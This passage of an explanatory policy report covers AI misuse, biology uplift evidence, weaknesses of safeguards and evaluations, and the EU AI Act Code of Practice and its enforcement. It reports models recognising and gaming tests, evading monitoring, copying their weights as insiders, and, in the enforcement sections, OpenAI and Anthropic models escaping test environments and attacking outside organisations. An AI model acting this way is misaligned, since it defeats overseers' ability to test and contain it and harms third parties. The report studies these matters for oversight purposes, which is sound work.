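Open-weight models have since become more important. They trailed the best closed models by less than a year, according to the November 2025 update on safeguards, also chaired by Bengio. American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that the chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash as examples and warned that removing the models later would take years.

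Misuse has grown as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to AI models, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent misuse. The centre described the attacks as faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This suggests the risk AI adds in hacking is real but still manageable, though it doesn't show how much of that risk comes from open release.

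### Biological misuse

By late 2024, test results on biological weapons looked alarming. Evaluators rated o1's plans for reproducing known biological threats above those of experts with PhDs 72 per cent of the time, and OpenAI raised its risk assessment from "low" to "medium". Tests of earlier models had found no significant advantage over using the internet.

Someone with a plan still has to make the weapon. OpenAI had not assessed whether o1 was useful to novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's help. A reader could therefore take the scores as an early warning, or think that the real obstacle was manual skill and materials. Bengio's report leaves the question open. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

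Hong and colleagues (February 2026) filled part of this gap in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The difference was not significant.

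The result is only partly reassuring, because those percentages correspond to about four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The trial is good evidence that test scores overstated what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't establish what they could do with much stronger ones.

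### Jobs, market power and energy

Bengio's report cites an estimate that the AI of the time could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, including by making workers more productive. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that overall job and wage figures had barely changed.

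A year later, Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) that undergraduate enrolment in these programmes was down by more than 12 per cent. That figure measures what students expect from the job market, so it is weaker evidence of lost jobs than the headline implies.

On market concentration, Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled 67 per cent of cloud computing, according to the report. The worry is partly about prices and power, and partly that a flaw in one widely used model could hit banks and hospitals at the same time. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. This shows how large the leading developers have become, but it doesn't measure their market share, and the spread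 of cheap Chinese models works against concentration.

AI's environmental impact was small but growing. Data centres and data transmission caused about 1 per cent of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI used between 10 and 28 per cent of data centres' energy, which puts AI's share of those emissions below 0.3 per cent. Energy per computation fell by 26 per cent a year, but computing power for training rose fourfold, so the energy used in the largest training runs roughly tripled every year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3).

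The report also cites a forecast that data centres would use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, which now looks too high. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected about 945 for 2030. However, the older forecast also counted cryptocurrency.

### Technical safeguards

According to the report, technical safeguards helped, but none could reliably prevent even openly unsafe outputs. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to resist, but outsiders could still find new attacks with low to moderate effort. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, had made progress, but it was unclear whether it would become useful enough to guide training and testing. Moderately skilled users could often get around monitoring.

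Safety evaluations were mostly spot checks, and companies sometimes gave outside evaluators only a few days with a new model. Engineers in some other safety-critical fields can quantify the risk of an unexpected failure, but no method could do this for AI. The report attributed part of this to a habit of building first and testing afterwards. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety, credited the report with identifying fundamental problems in the usual approaches.

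The November 2025 update was slightly more hopeful. Bengio and the writers said that developers were now combining safeguards in layers, so that one could catch what another missed. If three layers each missed one attack in ten and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. But an attack that gets past one layer may well get past the next, so the real protection is probably weaker.

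Adversarial training had also improved, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time, so even a defence that rarely fails gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. The number of companies with published safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they plan to use, had more than doubled to at least 12.

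In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues were more pessimistic about evaluations. They concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Monitoring has since become harder too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that no other monitoring method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

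## The EU Code of Practice and the dispute over its safety rules

The AI Act sets out its safety duties for the most capable models in only a few lines. Article 55(1), for example, requires state-of-the-art evaluation and an adequate level of security but doesn't define either. A company could spend a great deal on safety without knowing whether it had met the law, and the AI Office would have little basis for judging whether it had.

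The lawmakers left these details to the voluntary Code of Practice, which divides the duties into specific measures, according to the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026). A company that doesn't follow the Code has to demonstrate compliance some other way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and the drafters meant the Code to be used only until the EU has formal technical standards.

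### Four groups and three drafts

The AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code and required them to have no financial interests at stake. They worked in four groups. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern nearly all providers. The other three dealt only with the most capable models. Working Group 2 covered assessing risks, Working Group 3 covered technical ways of reducing them, and Working Group 4 covered how companies organise responsibility for them.

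Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation, with Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. Work on the Code began in October 2024, while Bengio and Privitera were also finishing the full International AI Safety Report. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) came out that November and set out three measures on technical risk mitigation. A company had to match its safeguards to levels of risk, write a safety report on each model, and use that report to decide whether to go ahead.

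The three safety groups later merged their work into a single Safety and Security Chapter, which includes altered versions of the three measures. All the chairs and vice-chairs of those groups jointly signed the chapter's opening statement, so there is no way to tell which rules Privitera wrote or argued for.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held workshops for the companies. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

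### How a new model passes through the chapter

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. Suppose a company wants to release a new model on 1 December and learns on 1 September that its training will exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The company has two weeks to notify the Commission. Within four weeks of notifying, by 13 October at the latest, it must approve a Safety and Security Framework, its own rulebook for managing risk. The framework describes when the company will run quick tests during training, the levels of risk it recognises, the safeguards each level requires and when it expects to reach the next level. This is close to the early warning system that the International AI Safety Report describes. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

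Next, the company identifies the risks. Every provider must assess these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

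The company also has to look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. These count as systemic only if they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant, widespread effect on the EU market.

The company then analyses each risk. It gathers outside information such as research and past incidents, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Allowing labels is realistic given the state of the science, but it makes companies' results hard to compare.

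Now the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose it has defined three levels for biology. A model at the first level offers nothing beyond a textbook, one at the second helps a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and one at the third helps an expert design a new one. The company's model scores just below the second level. The company must include a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get around the safeguards. With a score this close to the second level, it would struggle to justify placing the model at the first.

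If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. But the company defines the risk levels, decides what is acceptable and applies the test itself. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. Much of the chapter's effect therefore depends on whether the AI Office can recognise a bad justification and is willing to challenge it.

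The safeguards are of two kinds. Safety mitigations limit what users can do with the model, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse some requests or giving access only to vetted users at first. They must withstand people who try to break them, which is a demanding standard because researchers can still often get around such safeguards. Security mitigations protect the model from theft. The company must plan for at least insiders and a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The chapter counts AI models among the possible insiders, so a model that copies its weights to another computer is a security threat too. The chapter also mentions "other expected threat actors" but doesn't name foreign governments, which can afford far more than €1 million.

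The company must send the AI Office a Model Report by 1 December. In the report, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. It also provides its test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The model could then be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full evidence. The company normally has to update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

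The company must also assign responsibility for risk at every level. The simplest way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk and to assign monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products.

After release, the company has to report serious incidents. It has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines run from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The last commitment is to keep records, in some cases for ten years, and to publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

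### What changed between the first draft and the final text

| | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed systemic risks | Six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research | Four, with automated AI research now part of loss of control |
| Report to the AI Office | Before the decision it concerns | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later |
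| Going ahead despite too much risk | Possible with better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis | Possible only once the company has found the risk acceptable |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment to provide reporting channels and protection | Non-retaliation and reporting channels as examples of a healthy risk culture |

The chairs gave mostly general reasons for their changes. They wrote that in the third draft they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code. They dropped the performance indicators they had planned for each measure and tightened the reporting duties instead. In their statement on the final chapter, they referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

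One such constraint probably explains why discrimination is no longer on the main list. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can discriminate too. The later deadline for reports looks more like a concession to companies, since its stated purpose is to make bringing a model to market easier.

The change to the cost-benefit rule, by contrast, made the Code stricter. Under the first draft, a company could have argued that a model's benefits justified a risk it would otherwise have rejected. The final text removed this option, although a company can still set lenient criteria for which risks are acceptable.

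### Who signed

The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that signed the whole Code:

- **Large American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

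Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's Safety and Security Chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code. No Chinese companies were among the first signatories, according to TechInformed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are still not on the list. Euronews (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start, some of which have since dropped off the list.

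The number of signatures is a poor way to judge the safety chapter, because a company that doesn't make models with systemic risk can sign it and has to do almost nothing to comply. The chairs wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Most of the leading Western developers signed, which gives the AI Office a common format for comparing them. The big gap is in open-weight models, because Meta, which has released some of the best known, hasn't signed, and neither have the Chinese companies that now make many of the strongest.

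### Does the Code go too far?

Meta thought the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken the wrong course on AI, according to Euronews. The more serious legal objection is that the Code requires more than the Act. Article 55(1) doesn't mention a board committee or an executive for risk, and it doesn't require companies to give outside researchers free access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but the Code's safety chapter includes all three.

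The usual answer is that the Code is voluntary. A provider may depart from it, and even a signatory may organise its management differently if the result is suitable. This is legally correct, but companies still have a reason to sign, because the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. On the other hand, a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks requires somebody in the company to be responsible for them. Most of the chapter can reasonably be read as filling in the details of the law, though free access for outsiders is among the harder parts to defend on that basis.

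Open-weight developers have a better complaint. The chapter lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but that doesn't work for downloaded copies. The drafters knew of a related problem, because in the first draft they asked how a provider could monitor an open-weight model after release without harming its users. The final text allows companies to hold back the weights at first, which helps with the initial release decision but not with a danger they discover later.

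xAI's position is weaker evidence against the safety rules. TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", yet it signed this chapter. The costs would be harder to justify if the rules spread to many smaller companies. The chairs themselves warned that the Act's threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it or use other criteria so that the chapter would apply only at the frontier.

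### Or not far enough?

The chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". It had few competitors in July 2025, but the comparison with companies' own safety policies is fair. A company could rewrite a voluntary policy at any time, whereas a signatory must explain each change and give the regulator the new version.

Privitera and the other chairs nevertheless thought the chapter would fail unless the Commission did more. They asked for regular updates, perhaps every two years, and a channel for whistleblowers to report to the AI Office. They also wanted a team to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody had that job at the time. Their most specific request was for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 implementing the Act overall. Like KIRA in its proposal for a German institute, they also wanted better pay for technical experts. Before enforcement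 began in 2026, the office had 140 staff, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Civil society groups worry instead about fundamental rights. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warning that the Commission must not devote its enforcement "solely to cyber-offence and loss-of-control systemic risks". She wanted regulators to ask whether companies had properly considered fundamental rights.

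The chapter gives her some reason for concern. Companies must always set risk levels for the four listed risks. For discrimination or privacy, a company first decides whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, and it can often decide that it isn't. The Commission seems to read the duty more broadly, since it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that top providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Other EU laws still protect people against discrimination and privacy violations, but leaving these risks off the main list makes the developer less likely to look for them.

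### The first year of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the meantime, the signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

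The Commission can now demand information, inspect models and order a company to recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

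The first cases soon arose from incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

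On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody has yet found that either company broke the law.

### The research exemption

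The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting the agent into service. A Commission official replied that the office won't enforce the law in the testing phase but can act if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on the Euronews report. Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident had affected customers in the EU.

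Scannell's reading fits the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies experiment before they sell anything. But Article 55(1) covers risks that stem from a model's "development", and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Both companies also had other models on the EU market already, so the Commission may be able to examine their risk management without treating the escaped agents as products. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

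The Code partly supports the Commission's case. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and its safety chapter covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. It also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it helps companies follow. If the exemption applies, breaking a commitment in the Code wouldn't by itself justify a fine.

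Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after 2 August, for example because the company still hadn't fixed its test environment.

The official's position is awkward because the same test would be exempt or not depending on whether the agent got out. That gives companies a strong reason to contain their models, but they wouldn't know in advance how much containment is enough. Scannell's reading is clearer, but it would leave the AI Office unable to act on some of the most serious accidents, since companies often test models with their safeguards switched off.

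Politics could matter as much as the legal argument. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. By contrast, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, criticized Europe's initial response to the first intrusion as "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.
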